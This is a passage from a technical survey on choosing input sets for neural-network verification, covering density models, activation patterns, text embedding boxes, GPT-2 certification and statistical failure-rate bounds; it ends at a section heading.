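A better density model may not solve the problem either. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues that whether an input is anomalous shouldn't depend on how a computer represents it, but its density does. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) illustrates this with the transformation y = e^(−x), which can turn low-density values into high-density ones, whereas a linear transformation keeps the order of their densities. Cameras and image formats often apply non-linear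 brightness curves, so storing the same photographs with a different curve could change which of them belong to the densest 90%. The set would still hold 90% of the photographs, so the stated share is meaningful, but which pictures count as the "most typical" depends on the file format.

Later work on anomaly detection has had more success with flows trained on features from an existing image network than with flows trained on pixels. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (*On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, 2025) explain that pixel flows mostly learn low-level regularities. They replaced the flows in three feature-based detectors with flows whose determinant is constant. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products, they measured how often each detector ranks a defective product as more anomalous than a sound one. The average rose from 72.5% to 90.8% for one detector and from 92.7% to 94.5%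 for another, and stayed at about 91% for the third. On artificial data with up to 128 dimensions, a code's distance from the centre also tracked the true density, as the theory predicts.

A flow trained on extracted features is harder to use for verification. Feature extractors normally discard information, so a set of features can't be decoded into a unique set of pictures. The verifier would have to include the whole extractor in the problem, or the classifier would have to take the same features as input.

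The same paper also combines the two kinds of model by using a flow, instead of a fixed bell curve, to model the distribution of a VAE's codes. A latent set could then hold the correct share of the codes, with far fewer dimensions than a flow on pixels. But the flow's guarantees apply only to the codes, and the VAE's reconstruction error remains.

### Bounding the probability of failure

A proof over a level set also limits how often the network fails. If the property holds throughout a set containing 90% of the probability, the network fails on at most 10% of inputs. To guarantee fewer than one failure in a million, the set must contain 99.9999% of the probability, which raises the radius in the two-dimensional example from 3.89 to 16.7. A single counterexample in that larger set would make the proof impossible, even if such inputs were extremely rare.

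Probabilistic verification avoids this by adding up the probability of the regions where the property holds. The user supplies an input distribution, and the program returns guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that the network behaves safely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do this for inputs that follow a bell curve:

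1. Start with a box that holds nearly all of the probability.
2. Take the undecided box with the highest probability, run the network on random points in it, and split the box roughly along the border between safe and unsafe points.
3. Use bound propagation to label each piece safe, unsafe or undecided.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every undecided piece has a very small probability.

The probability of safe behaviour is at least the total probability of the safe boxes and at most 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe ones. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its ranges.

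Li and colleagues compared their program with ProbStar, an earlier tool, on nine ACAS Xu networks and on a controller that lands a simulated rocket. The table shows their narrowest and widest results for each problem:

| Problem | Inputs | Gap between limits | Time | ProbStar's gap | ProbStar's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, network 1-6 | 5 | 0.015 | 47 s | 0.063 | 316 s |
| ACAS Xu, network 3-7 | 5 | 0.076 | 386 s | 0.086 | 465 s |
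| Rocket, network 1, left tilt | 9 | 0.079 | 13 s | 0.357 | 117 s |
| Rocket, network 0, right tilt | 9 | 0.652 | 34 s | 0.715 | 141 s |

For ACAS Xu network 1-6, the probability of safe behaviour lies between 98.5% and 100%. This is useful because an ordinary verifier would report the property as violated after finding one counterexample. Plain branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks. But with only nine inputs, the gap between the lower and upper bounds can be as wide as 0.65, which gives little information about how safe the controller is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method isn't practical for the 784 pixels of an MNIST picture.

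The limits are also only as reliable as the input distribution. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, warn that choosing one exact distribution without enough evidence creates false confidence. Their method accepts ranges of probabilities for each input and partial knowledge of how the inputs depend on each other. It computes limits that hold for every distribution consistent with this information.

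Suppose a network is safe whenever ten sensor readings are all in their normal ranges, and each reading is normal 99% of the time. If the sensors fail independently, all ten are normal 90.4% of the time. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the figure could be anywhere from 90%, when no two sensors ever fail together, to 99%, when all ten always fail together. The guarantee is then 90%, slightly weaker than under independence. With 784 pixels instead of ten sensors, the same reasoning guarantees nothing, because the 1% chances add up to more than 100%.

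## Sets defined by the network's own activations

An activation pattern defines an input set without a second model. It lists some of the neurons in the network under test and specifies whether each must be on or off. The set contains every input that puts those neurons in the required states, so anyone can check whether an input belongs by running the network on it.

### From neurons to regions

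Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use a small network with two inputs as an example. Its first layer computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂). A pattern that requires the first neuron to be on and the second to be off describes the region

x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0,

which is a quarter of the plane. Within it, the later layers reduce to a score of 0.5(x₁ − x₂) for class 1 and the negative of that for class 2, so class 1 always wins. The region contains both (0, −1) and (0, −1000). An epsilon ball around (0, −1) could only have a radius below 0.5, because the two scores are equal at (−0.5, −0.5).

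Gopinath and colleagues prove that if a pattern also fixes every neuron that feeds into a fixed neuron, the region is convex and each fixed neuron contributes one linear inequality. They also note that fixing every neuron to its state for one input gives a tiny region, which may contain only that input and a few near-copies. A useful pattern therefore leaves some neurons free. A pattern on a later layer alone describes a union of convex regions, one for each combination of states in the earlier layers. In the example, the points (2, 0) and (0, −1) put both second-layer neurons in the same states, although the second neuron of the first layer is on for (2, 0) and off for (0, −1).

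Activation patterns simplify verification by removing case splits. Geng and colleagues replace a ReLU v = max(0, u) with linear constraints: v = u and u ≥ 0 if the neuron must be on, or v = 0 and u ≤ 0 if it must be off. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier's search tree as a tree of partial activation patterns, so defining the input set with a pattern settles part of the search in advance. One of the MNIST networks in these experiments has four layers of 256 neurons. A pattern that fixes 751 of the 1,024 neurons leaves at most 2²⁷³ cases instead of 2¹⁰²⁴.

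### Mining a pattern for each digit

Geng and colleagues build one pattern per class from labelled training pictures. For each neuron, their program counts the share of the class's pictures that turn it on, then compares this share with a threshold δ:

- If the share is at least δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be on.
- If the share is at most 1 − δ, the pattern requires it to be off.
- Otherwise, the neuron stays free.

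In a small demonstration, a network with six neurons classifies points in the plane. For all ten points of one class, five of the neurons each stay in the same state, on or off. The second neuron is on for two of the points and off for eight. At δ = 1, the program leaves this neuron free, and all ten points follow the pattern. At δ = 0.8, it would require the neuron to be off, which excludes two of the points. Lowering δ fixes more neurons and shrinks the set.

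A δ of 0.99 doesn't mean that 99% of the pictures follow the pattern, because each neuron can exclude a different 1%. With hundreds of fixed neurons, these exclusions add up. On the MNIST test set, the numbers were:

| δ | Zeros following the pattern for 0 (of 980) | Other digits following it | Pictures following their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Cases of a picture following another digit's pattern |
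|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

Going from 1.00 to 0.99 removes almost all the intruders but also a fifth of the zeros. Below 0.99, the patterns exclude most of the real digits, and there are few intruders left to remove.

Geng and colleagues also checked whether any picture, real or not, could follow the patterns of two digits at once. They could construct such a picture for every pair of digits at δ = 1, but proved that none exists for any pair at δ = 0.99. Some of these proofs were trivial because one pattern required a neuron to be on and the other required it to be off.

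### What the 84% result proves

The main result concerns the digit 1 at δ = 0.99. With P₁ for its pattern, Marabou proved that

for all x in [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴: if x follows P₁, then f(x)₁ > f(x)ⱼ for every other digit j.

The proof covers every greyscale picture that follows the pattern, without using an epsilon ball. The pattern holds for 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of the digit 1 (84%), whereas balls around the training pictures covered none of the test set. The 84% figure is for one digit and one network. At the same δ, the patterns for the other digits contain between 71% and 82% of their test pictures.

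The looser pattern at δ = 1 contains 99% of the 1s in the test set, but the same property fails on it. Marabou found counterexamples for four of the nine wrong digits, even within a distance of 0.2 from a single training picture.

In other experiments, Geng and colleagues combined patterns with balls, so the input set contained only pictures that were close to a given picture and followed its class's pattern. They took seven MNIST queries from VNN-COMP 2021 with known adversarial examples. With patterns at δ = 0.99, they proved all seven at ε = 0.05 and six at ε = 0.3. The adversarial examples are still in the balls and the network still misclassifies them, but the input set excludes them because they don't follow the pattern. These radii therefore can't be compared with those in ordinary robustness proofs.

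The same applies to the claim of bounds ten times larger on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.12 and δ = 0.90, the verifier proved three of seven queries and found counterexamples for the other four. Each query checked only one of the nine wrong classes. An ε of 0.12 is about 31/255, and Tramèr and colleagues mention that changes of 25/255 reliably fool people, so some pictures in the ball may really belong to another class. The low δ probably also makes the sets narrow, since on MNIST only 8% of test pictures follow their own digit's pattern at 0.90.

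### Freeing neurons that the proof doesn't need

A mined pattern fixes every neuron on which the training pictures mostly agree, whether or not the proof needs it. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues propose three algorithms for finding minimal patterns, which stop being provable if any further neuron becomes free.

Coarsen starts with the mined pattern and frees one neuron at a time, running the verifier after each change. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free. Otherwise, Coarsen fixes it again. This takes one verifier call per neuron.

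StochCoarsen frees a random group of neurons at once and keeps the change if the proof succeeds. Choosing the size of the group is difficult. If a proof needs s particular neurons and the program keeps each neuron constrained with probability θ, it keeps all s constrained with probability θˢ. Setting θ = e^(−1/s) makes this probability 1/e, so about 37% of attempts succeed. Since s isn't known in advance, the program adjusts θ as it runs.

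OptAdvPrune uses adversarial examples to estimate which neurons must stay fixed. Suppose a proved pattern for four neurons is (on, off, free, on), and an adversarial example produces (on, off, on, off). They conflict only at the fourth neuron, so freeing it would let the adversarial example into the set. When there are several conflicts, any one of them might be enough to exclude the example, but the program keeps all of those neurons fixed. It collects these neurons over many attacks and calls the verifier only at the end.

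On the MNIST network with 1,024 neurons, the results for two of the digits were:

| Method | Digit | Fixed neurons | Verifier calls | Test pictures following the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern, δ = 0.99 | 0 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 0 | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 0 | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 0 | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |
| Mined pattern, δ = 0.99 | 1 | 745 | 1 | 70.1% |
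| Coarsen | 1 | 491 | 745 | 98.6% |
| StochCoarsen | 1 | 559 | 27 | 93.7% |
| OptAdvPrune | 1 | 630 | 18 | 85.5% |

The mined pattern for digit 1 contains 70% of the test pictures here but 84% in the earlier paper, at the same δ. The gain from Coarsen is much larger than this discrepancy. However, Coarsen could take up to 63 hours, since it makes 751 calls with a limit of five minutes each. When a call times out, the program leaves the neuron fixed, so with a faster verifier it might find a smaller pattern.

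It is less clear how many of these pictures a proof covers, because the paper allows two kinds of proof and its MNIST results don't separate them. One kind covers all pictures that follow the pattern, and the other covers only those that also lie in an epsilon ball. With the second kind, a test picture could follow the pattern and still not be covered.

On the ACAS Xu map described earlier, balls around three points covered 4.23% of the "weak left" region. A single pattern mined from the same three points covered 10.61%. One mined from the whole region covered 26.36%, and removing the constraints on unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43%. The best pattern still left out about two thirds of the region, even though the map has only two dimensions.

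For VGG-19, a large image classifier, the researchers could only estimate minimal patterns on the 8,192 neurons of its fully connected layers, because no verifier could check them. For each selected picture, they generated 100 adversarial examples with each of two attacks, and none satisfied the patterns. But those attacks only tried to change the predicted class. An attacker who knew the pattern could also try to satisfy it, and only a proof could show that no such attack would succeed.

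### Rules from decision trees

Gopinath and colleagues instead learn patterns by recording a layer's activations on many inputs and training a decision tree to predict the network's answer from them. Each path through the tree that ends in a single answer becomes a rule. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents this method as a finished tool whose rules can use thresholds, such as "neuron 7 is above 0.7", as well as whether neurons are on or off.

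One rule for the digit 2 uses a layer of 32 neurons. On held-out pictures its precision is 94.7%, so about one in twenty of the pictures it selects isn't a correctly classified 2. It selects 18.4% of all the correctly classified 2s. A rule for the digit 5 has 100% precision and selects 78.2% of the correctly classified 5s, but it uses the network's last layer, which has one neuron for each digit, so it comes close to restating the network's answer. Gopinath and colleagues warned in 2019 that patterns too close to the output are uninteresting for this reason.

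To prove a rule, *Prophecy* takes the training pictures that satisfy it and goes through up to three steps:

1. Let each pixel and each neuron in the layer vary over the range it has in those pictures, and ask Marabou to rule out every wrong class.
2. For any classes that remain, restrict the layer's values to those of one picture.
3. If some still remain, restrict the pixels to that picture as well.

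The last step always succeeds because only one picture is left. A completed proof may therefore cover a large region for some wrong classes and a single picture for others, so the user needs to know at which step the proof succeeded for each class.

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses activation patterns to explain a network rather than to prove properties of it. It extracts logical rules from neurons that respond mainly to one class, and applies the method to a six-layer Transformer that recognises emotions in Twitter posts. On four small benchmarks, the rules matched the network's predictions on 90% to 93% of inputs. Such rules can help people understand a network, but the mismatches mean they can't guarantee how it behaves.

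### A classifier for "the road bends right"

Mined patterns are tied to the classes that a network predicts. Engineers often want to state a rule whose condition isn't one of the network's outputs, such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, never steer far to the left". *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to do this for a network that Audi developed. The network takes a camera image and returns the next point and direction for the car to follow.

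People first label training pictures by whether the road bends right. A small classifier h then learns to predict this label from the values v at a late layer of the driving network. If g denotes the layers after that point, the property becomes

for all v in V: if h(v) = "bends right", then g(v) does not steer far left.

The verifier analyses only h and g, so the millions of neurons in the earlier layers don't add to its computation. Like the invertible encoding heads described earlier, this approach has no reconstruction error.

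The remaining problem is choosing V, the set of values that the layer can take. Bound propagation from the pixels gives a V that contains every possible value, but when each pixel could vary over its whole range, the verifier always returned counterexamples that experts rejected, such as pictures without any texture. The researchers instead record the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training data. They assume that real pictures produce values within these ranges and prove the property under that assumption. While the car drives, a monitor checks each picture's values and warns if any fall outside the ranges. This is called assume-guarantee verification, since the proof is valid only while the assumption holds.

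Separate ranges can still be too loose, so the researchers sometimes also record the difference between neighbouring neurons. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1 in the training data. A limit on the difference excludes the pair (1, 0), which the two ranges alone would allow. The monitor can check this limit with one subtraction.

The researchers used training data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway and proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead on such bends, and they suspect that the network itself was at fault. For some other conditions, the method failed before verification began. A classifier for traffic in the next lane, for example, did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded information that the network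 didn't need for steering.

The classifier's errors also limit the guarantee, because the proof doesn't cover pictures in which h overlooks a right bend. Wrongly marking a straight road as a right bend only adds an unnecessary input to the set. Let γ be the share of all pictures in which h overlooks a right bend. The paper then claims the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaved safely on every training picture that h overlooked. The monitor can't detect these errors, because a picture's values can lie within the recorded ranges even when h misclassifies it.

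### When the set depends on the network

A picture that follows a pattern can still be noise. The first layer of the MNIST network has 256 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, so the pixels can change in at least 784 − 256 = 528 independent directions without affecting any of these sums. Adding static in those directions leaves every neuron unchanged, so the picture follows the same pattern as long as its pixels stay between black and white. Such pictures are spurious inputs, and a counterexample among them may be uninformative.

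Geng and colleagues reply that both kinds of counterexample are useful, because a good picture reveals a fault in the network and a "garbage" one shows how to refine the pattern. Refining the pattern is reasonable when a person has judged the picture. Without that check, a user could keep narrowing the pattern until the proof succeeded. Coarsen has a related weakness because, like the programs that enlarge boxes around a picture, it enlarges the set for as long as the network's answer stays the same.

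A pattern could require only that the score for 1 be the highest. It would then contain every picture that the network classifies as a 1, and the proof would be trivial. High coverage is therefore impressive only if the pattern uses neurons far enough from the output. The mined patterns are not this trivial, because they come from labelled pictures and span several layers. The failed proofs at δ = 1 also show that the property doesn't hold automatically.

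Even so, the proof is about the network's output, not the digit in the picture. If a 6 follows a pattern that provably leads to the output "0", the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies it. The evidence that this is rare comes from the test set, where the patterns at δ = 0.99 selected 7,815 pictures of the right digit and 24 of a wrong one. For an individual picture, the proof adds nothing about the output, because checking the pattern requires running the network, which already gives the output. The pattern may still indicate how far to trust that output, but this evidence is statistical and doesn't depend on the proof.

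Retraining also changes the set, as it does with the invertible heads. A pattern refers to particular neurons, and neuron 12 may respond to something else after retraining. A developer who retrains a network to remove a counterexample must therefore mine a new pattern, and the old counterexample may not be in the new set even if the network still gets it wrong. In the Audi method, a developer would have to retrain h and record the ranges again, but could reuse the human labels, which don't depend on the network.

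## Input sets for text

A word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. But a language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. A verifier can put an epsilon ball around these numbers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard choice for verifying transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

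By their calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest sentence that differs by one token. The ball would have to be about 14 to 33 times as wide to reach a second sentence. A proof over it therefore covers only one real input, and anyone could check that input by running the network on it. A small ball around a photograph at least models an attacker who can alter pixels slightly, but a person typing into a chatbot can't move an embedding 3% of the way to another word.

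### The embedding gap

Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate the problem with an input that has two possible values, "Yes" and "No", which a program encodes as 0 and 1. A user can specify that x = 0 or x = 1, but each "or" makes verification take much more computation. Twenty such inputs have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. The usual solution is to allow the whole range 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which adds meaningless values such as 0.97.

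Suppose a network takes the answer "No" or "Yes", encoded as x = 0 or x = 1, and computes |2x − 1| − 0.5. We want to prove that its output is positive. The output is 0.5 for both answers, so the property holds for every input that can occur. But at x = 0.5 the output is −0.5, so a verifier that checks the whole interval from 0 to 1 can return a counterexample that encodes neither answer. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between the things a user reasons about and the numbers a verifier handles.

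The gap is wider for sentences. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) study classifiers whose input is an embedding of a whole sentence from a separate encoder. Most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, and the encoder can't turn an embedding back into text. People therefore can't read and judge a counterexample that a verifier finds there, whereas they can judge the pictures from an image decoder.

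Casadio and colleagues also use the term for a different fault, in which an encoder places two sentences with different meanings close together. Even a small region may then contain sentences that need different answers.

### Boxes around rewrites

Their alternative to the ball starts from sentences that mean the same thing. They apply it to two classifiers. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which laws may require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions, which a chatbot may need to avoid answering. The method has five steps:

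1. Rewrite each sentence in several ways. A program introduces typing errors ("Are you a robt?"), or repeats, deletes and reorders words. Language models supply freer rephrasings.
2. Turn the original and its rewrites into embeddings.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings.
4. Train the classifier on the points in each box where it does worst.
5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout each box.

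If three embeddings lie at (0.1, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.9), the box around them runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.9 in the second. In the experiments, each embedding has 30 coordinates. If the points lie along a diagonal, a box aligned with the original axes is mostly empty. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate the coordinates so that the axes follow the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

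They would ideally use the convex hull of the rewrites, but consider that computing it in so many dimensions would take too much computation. The hull would also exclude the embedding of almost every new rewrite, because seven points span at most six dimensions and their hull is therefore flat in a 30-dimensional space. A box leaves some room around the points in every direction in which they differ.

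### How many rewrites the boxes contain

To measure coverage, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 rewrites of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones, and counted how many fell inside at least one ball or box. They then used two verifiers, ERAN and Marabou, to try to verify an ordinarily trained classifier on the balls and boxes. A dash means they reported no result for Marabou.

| Questions | Input sets | Rewrites inside | Sets proved by ERAN | Sets proved by Marabou |
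|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Balls, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | – |
| Robot | Balls, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% | 1.79% |
| Robot | Boxes around word-level rewrites | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% |
| Robot | One large box | 50.91% | 0.00% | – |
| Medical | Balls, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% | – |
| Medical | Balls, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 5.00% | 37.96% |
| Medical | Boxes around rephrasings | 28.74% | 50.09% | 61.57% |
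| Medical | One large box | 37.13% | 0.00% | – |

The smallest balls are easy to verify but nearly useless, because for the medical questions they contain only 10 of the 11,209 rewrites. Larger balls contain many more, but the proofs mostly fail.

The boxes do better than balls of similar size, so the shape of a set matters as well as its size. For the robot questions, the average box has only 1.3 times the volume of the larger ball, yet the boxes contain more rewrites and Marabou proves over six times as many boxes as balls. The medical boxes have 200 times the volume of the larger ball, but over 30 dimensions that makes them only about 19% wider on average. They contain about the same share of rewrites as the balls, and the verifiers prove far more of the boxes.

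The 47.67% counts rewrites in every box, including boxes that the verifier couldn't prove, so the proofs cover a smaller share. If the proved boxes contain a proportional share of these rewrites, Marabou's proofs cover about 5.6% of the rewrites of robot questions (47.67% × 11.69%) and 17.7% of the medical ones.

The rewrites are also easier to cover than new questions would be, because the program made them by editing the same sentences it had drawn the boxes around, often with the same kinds of edits. These percentages don't measure how often the boxes would cover questions about robots that are worded in ways the data set doesn't include.

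Training on the boxes makes more of the proofs succeed. Casadio and colleagues report that it generally works better than training on ordinary balls or adding the rewrites to the training data. The encoder stays fixed while the classifier learns, so retraining doesn't change the boxes, whereas it would change activation patterns.

### The safeNLP benchmark

The same team turned this method into safeNLP, the VNN-COMP benchmark on questions to chatbots. Ladner and colleagues describe its two classifiers, one for each kind of question. Each takes 30 numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU nodes. The benchmark draws 1,080 boxes at random and allows 20 seconds for each, for a total of six hours, the competition's limit.

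The classifiers are tiny, but a proof also applies to the system that includes the much larger encoder, because if a sentence's embedding lies in a proved box, the whole system classifies it correctly. As with the invertible heads and the Audi network, there is no reconstruction error.

Every query requires the classifier to answer "positive", meaning that the sentence is a question about robots or a medical question. The other class contains all remaining sentences, which have no common meaning to draw a box around. A classifier that always answers "positive" would pass all 1,080 queries, so a good result on safeNLP is useful only if the classifier is also accurate on ordinary sentences from both classes.

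### Rewrites with the wrong meaning

The classifier must give every point in a box the original sentence's label, which may be wrong for a bad rewrite. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a chatbot, to rephrase a message in which the user says they like chatting to a human and asks whether they are talking to one. One suggestion was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is a machine. If the embedding of that sentence lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it.

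Simple edits can also change the meaning of a text. Adding "not" to a question about being a chatbot usually leaves the question the same, but changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" reverses the meaning, so the researchers didn't use negation on the medical questions. They also cite earlier work in which replacing "good" with "best" changed whether one sentence followed from another.

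Even if every rewrite keeps its meaning, the space between them may contain the embedding of an unrelated sentence. Casadio and colleagues propose reporting this as a separate figure, the embedding error, and test for it with sentences from the opposite class. To filter the rewrites themselves, they use human judgements, the overlap in wording and the cosine similarity of the embeddings:

cos(v₁, v₂) = v₁·v₂ / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖).

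Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. But it compares the encoder's own outputs, so it can't detect when the encoder wrongly treats two sentences as similar. Human judgements don't depend on the encoder, but people can only check a sample.

For boxes around many sentences, the researchers also use a program that trims the box to exclude known sentences of the wrong class. Suppose a box runs from 0 to 1 in both coordinates and contains a sentence of the wrong class at (0.9, 0.6). The program can move the right side to just below 0.9 or the top to just below 0.6, and it chooses the cut that loses fewer sentences of the right class. A slightly reworded version of the excluded sentence may still be inside the box. If the classifier labels that version correctly, the proof cannot succeed, because of a flaw in the box rather than in the classifier.

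### Beyond a single box

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, extend the training step to more complicated sets. A user can write the input condition P as any combination of ranges joined by "and", "or" and "not". The output condition Q can also be a logical formula, such as "do not advise clear of conflict" for ACAS Xu. Training then minimises

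λ · (ordinary error) + (1 − λ) · (largest penalty for violating Q that an attack finds within P),

where λ sets the balance between accuracy and the property. The penalty grows with the size of the violation.

For text, this would allow an input set such as "inside the box for this question, but not inside a small box around that intruder", which would remove much less of the original box than cutting off a whole side. But Flinkow and colleagues tested their framework on MNIST and a drone controller, so its benefit for sentences is still unknown. A verifier still has to prove the property after training.

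### Input sets for GPT-style models

The classifiers in safeNLP have a few thousand weights. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million, and current models are far larger. Research on verifying GPT-style models still mostly uses small epsilon balls, and it usually proves properties of the model's internal parts rather than its answers.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) analyses the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. For each head, the input set is a ball around every token's vector as it enters the head, with a radius between 0.1% and 5% of the vector's length. The method is most accurate for radii up to about 0.4%. In the later layers, each vector depends on the whole preceding text, so there is no simple way to tell which sentences, if any, the balls contain.

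Zhang and colleagues centered epsilon balls on the input token embeddings of GPT-2 small. On 60 prompts that repeat a name, they checked whether the token an attention head attends to most stays the same throughout the ball. They compared two heads that earlier research had assigned the same role. At ε = 0.0005, the method certified one head on all 60 prompts and the other on only 1.7% of them. This difference is real within the ball, but the ball is too small to turn any token into another, so the difference may never appear on actual text.

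In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used BERT-tiny, a much smaller language model, and built the input set from five paraphrases of a sentence. Two heads looked equally stable over an ordinary ball but differed over three sets of paraphrases, where the method certified one head in 43% to 57% of cases and the other in 0% to 57%.

Their results for the first layer are full proofs. For bounds through the whole network, they estimate one error term by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor (2 for GPT-2). They found no counterexample to any certificate in 450 checks, but a sampled estimate can be too small, so the whole-network results are weaker than a proof. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 2,700 seconds per sample. An attack found no violation in 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified ones may also be stable.

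A different input set contains every combination of synonyms. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the convex hull of the embeddings of each token's synonyms and combine the hulls:

X = hull(synonyms of token 1) × hull(synonyms of token 2) × … × hull(synonyms of token n).

If a sentence has ten words and each has five possible versions, there are 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) possible sentences. The set X contains them all, although the user only has to supply 50 embeddings. It also contains points that no text can produce, such as the one halfway between the embeddings of "big" and "large".

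Verifiers can't yet propagate X through a full language model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new hull at each layer from the values that altered sentences produce there. A combination of synonyms that they didn't run may produce values outside this hull, so the proof at that layer may not cover it. Each proof is also limited to a single layer, where it bounds the difference between the layer's values and those of a simpler network that researchers use to interpret them.

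Proving that a model's answer stays the same over such a set would often be impossible anyway. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the most likely next token in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a different wording can call for a different continuation.

### Proving a property over a finite set of sequences

A user can avoid the embedding gap by defining the set in terms of tokens. The set then contains only token sequences, with no points between them, so every counterexample is a sequence that someone could type.

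Suppose a small transformer reads four tokens, each a number from 0 to 63, and should return the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them, and if every answer is right, this proves that the network is correct on every input. A computer can't test every input to GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and therefore about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

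When inputs begin the same way, a verifier can process the shared beginning just once. Casadio and colleagues describe a verifier called ARC, which checks sets of edited sentences on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time. ARC stores the network's state after each shared beginning and reuses it. For sentences with ten positions and two choices for each, running all 1,024 sentences separately takes 10,240 steps. Computing each shared beginning only once takes 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 steps.

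A proof can be much shorter if it uses the structure of the network. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is a sum with one term per token:

lead = a₁(t₁) + a₂(t₂) + a₃(t₃) + a₄(t₄).

The smallest possible lead is the sum of the smallest values of the four terms. Finding it takes 4 × 64 = 256 evaluations instead of 16.8 million, and if the result is positive, the network gives the right answer on every sequence in the set. But in a transformer, attention makes each token's contribution depend on the other tokens. A short proof has to use a worst-case bound on this interaction, so the accuracy it guarantees may be lower than the network's actual accuracy.

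In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues used this approach to write compact proofs for small transformers. Such a proof guarantees that the network answers at least a stated share of all possible sequences correctly. It needs a rule for the right answer, which exists for finding the largest number in a sequence but not for most questions people ask a chatbot. For ordinary language, nearly all possible sequences would be gibberish, so a network could answer a high share correctly and still fail on the few that make sense.

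### Certifying a failure rate over prompts

Another way to avoid embeddings is to replace the input set with a distribution over prompts. The user writes a program that generates prompts at random, for example by choosing a question about robots, a way of phrasing it and some unrelated text to put in front. They then run the model on a sample of these prompts, judge each answer and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Isha Chaudhary and colleagues certify language models this way.

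If the model fails on none of n independent prompts, the upper limit with 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is about 1% for 300 prompts and 0.3% for 1,000. With 5 failures in 1,000 prompts, the limit is about 1.05%. The calculation doesn't use the model's weights, so it works for a model of any size, including one available only through a company's website.

In exchange, the guarantee allows failures. Suppose a particular phrase makes the model claim to be human, and the program includes it in one in 100,000 prompts. A sample of 1,000 prompts misses the phrase 99% of the time. An attacker who knows the phrase can use it in every message, and the certified failure rate would still be correct, because it describes only the program's prompts.

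## Images inside a control loop

When a vehicle steers by camera, each steering decision changes what the camera records next. SEVIN verifies single steering decisions, but to prove that an aircraft stays on a runway, a verifier has to follow the whole series. At every step it needs a new input set containing all the images that the camera could record in any state the aircraft may have reached.

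A generative model can supply these images. Let g(s, z) be the image generated for a state s, such as a position and a heading, and a latent code z in Z. If C is the controller and "next" stands for the equations of motion, the reachable states follow from

Rₜ₊₁ = { next(s, C(g(s, z))) : s in Rₜ, z in Z }.

The vehicle is safe if no Rₜ contains an unsafe state. If Rₜ is too large, the next input set is also too large, so errors in one step carry over to all later ones.

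### A generated runway

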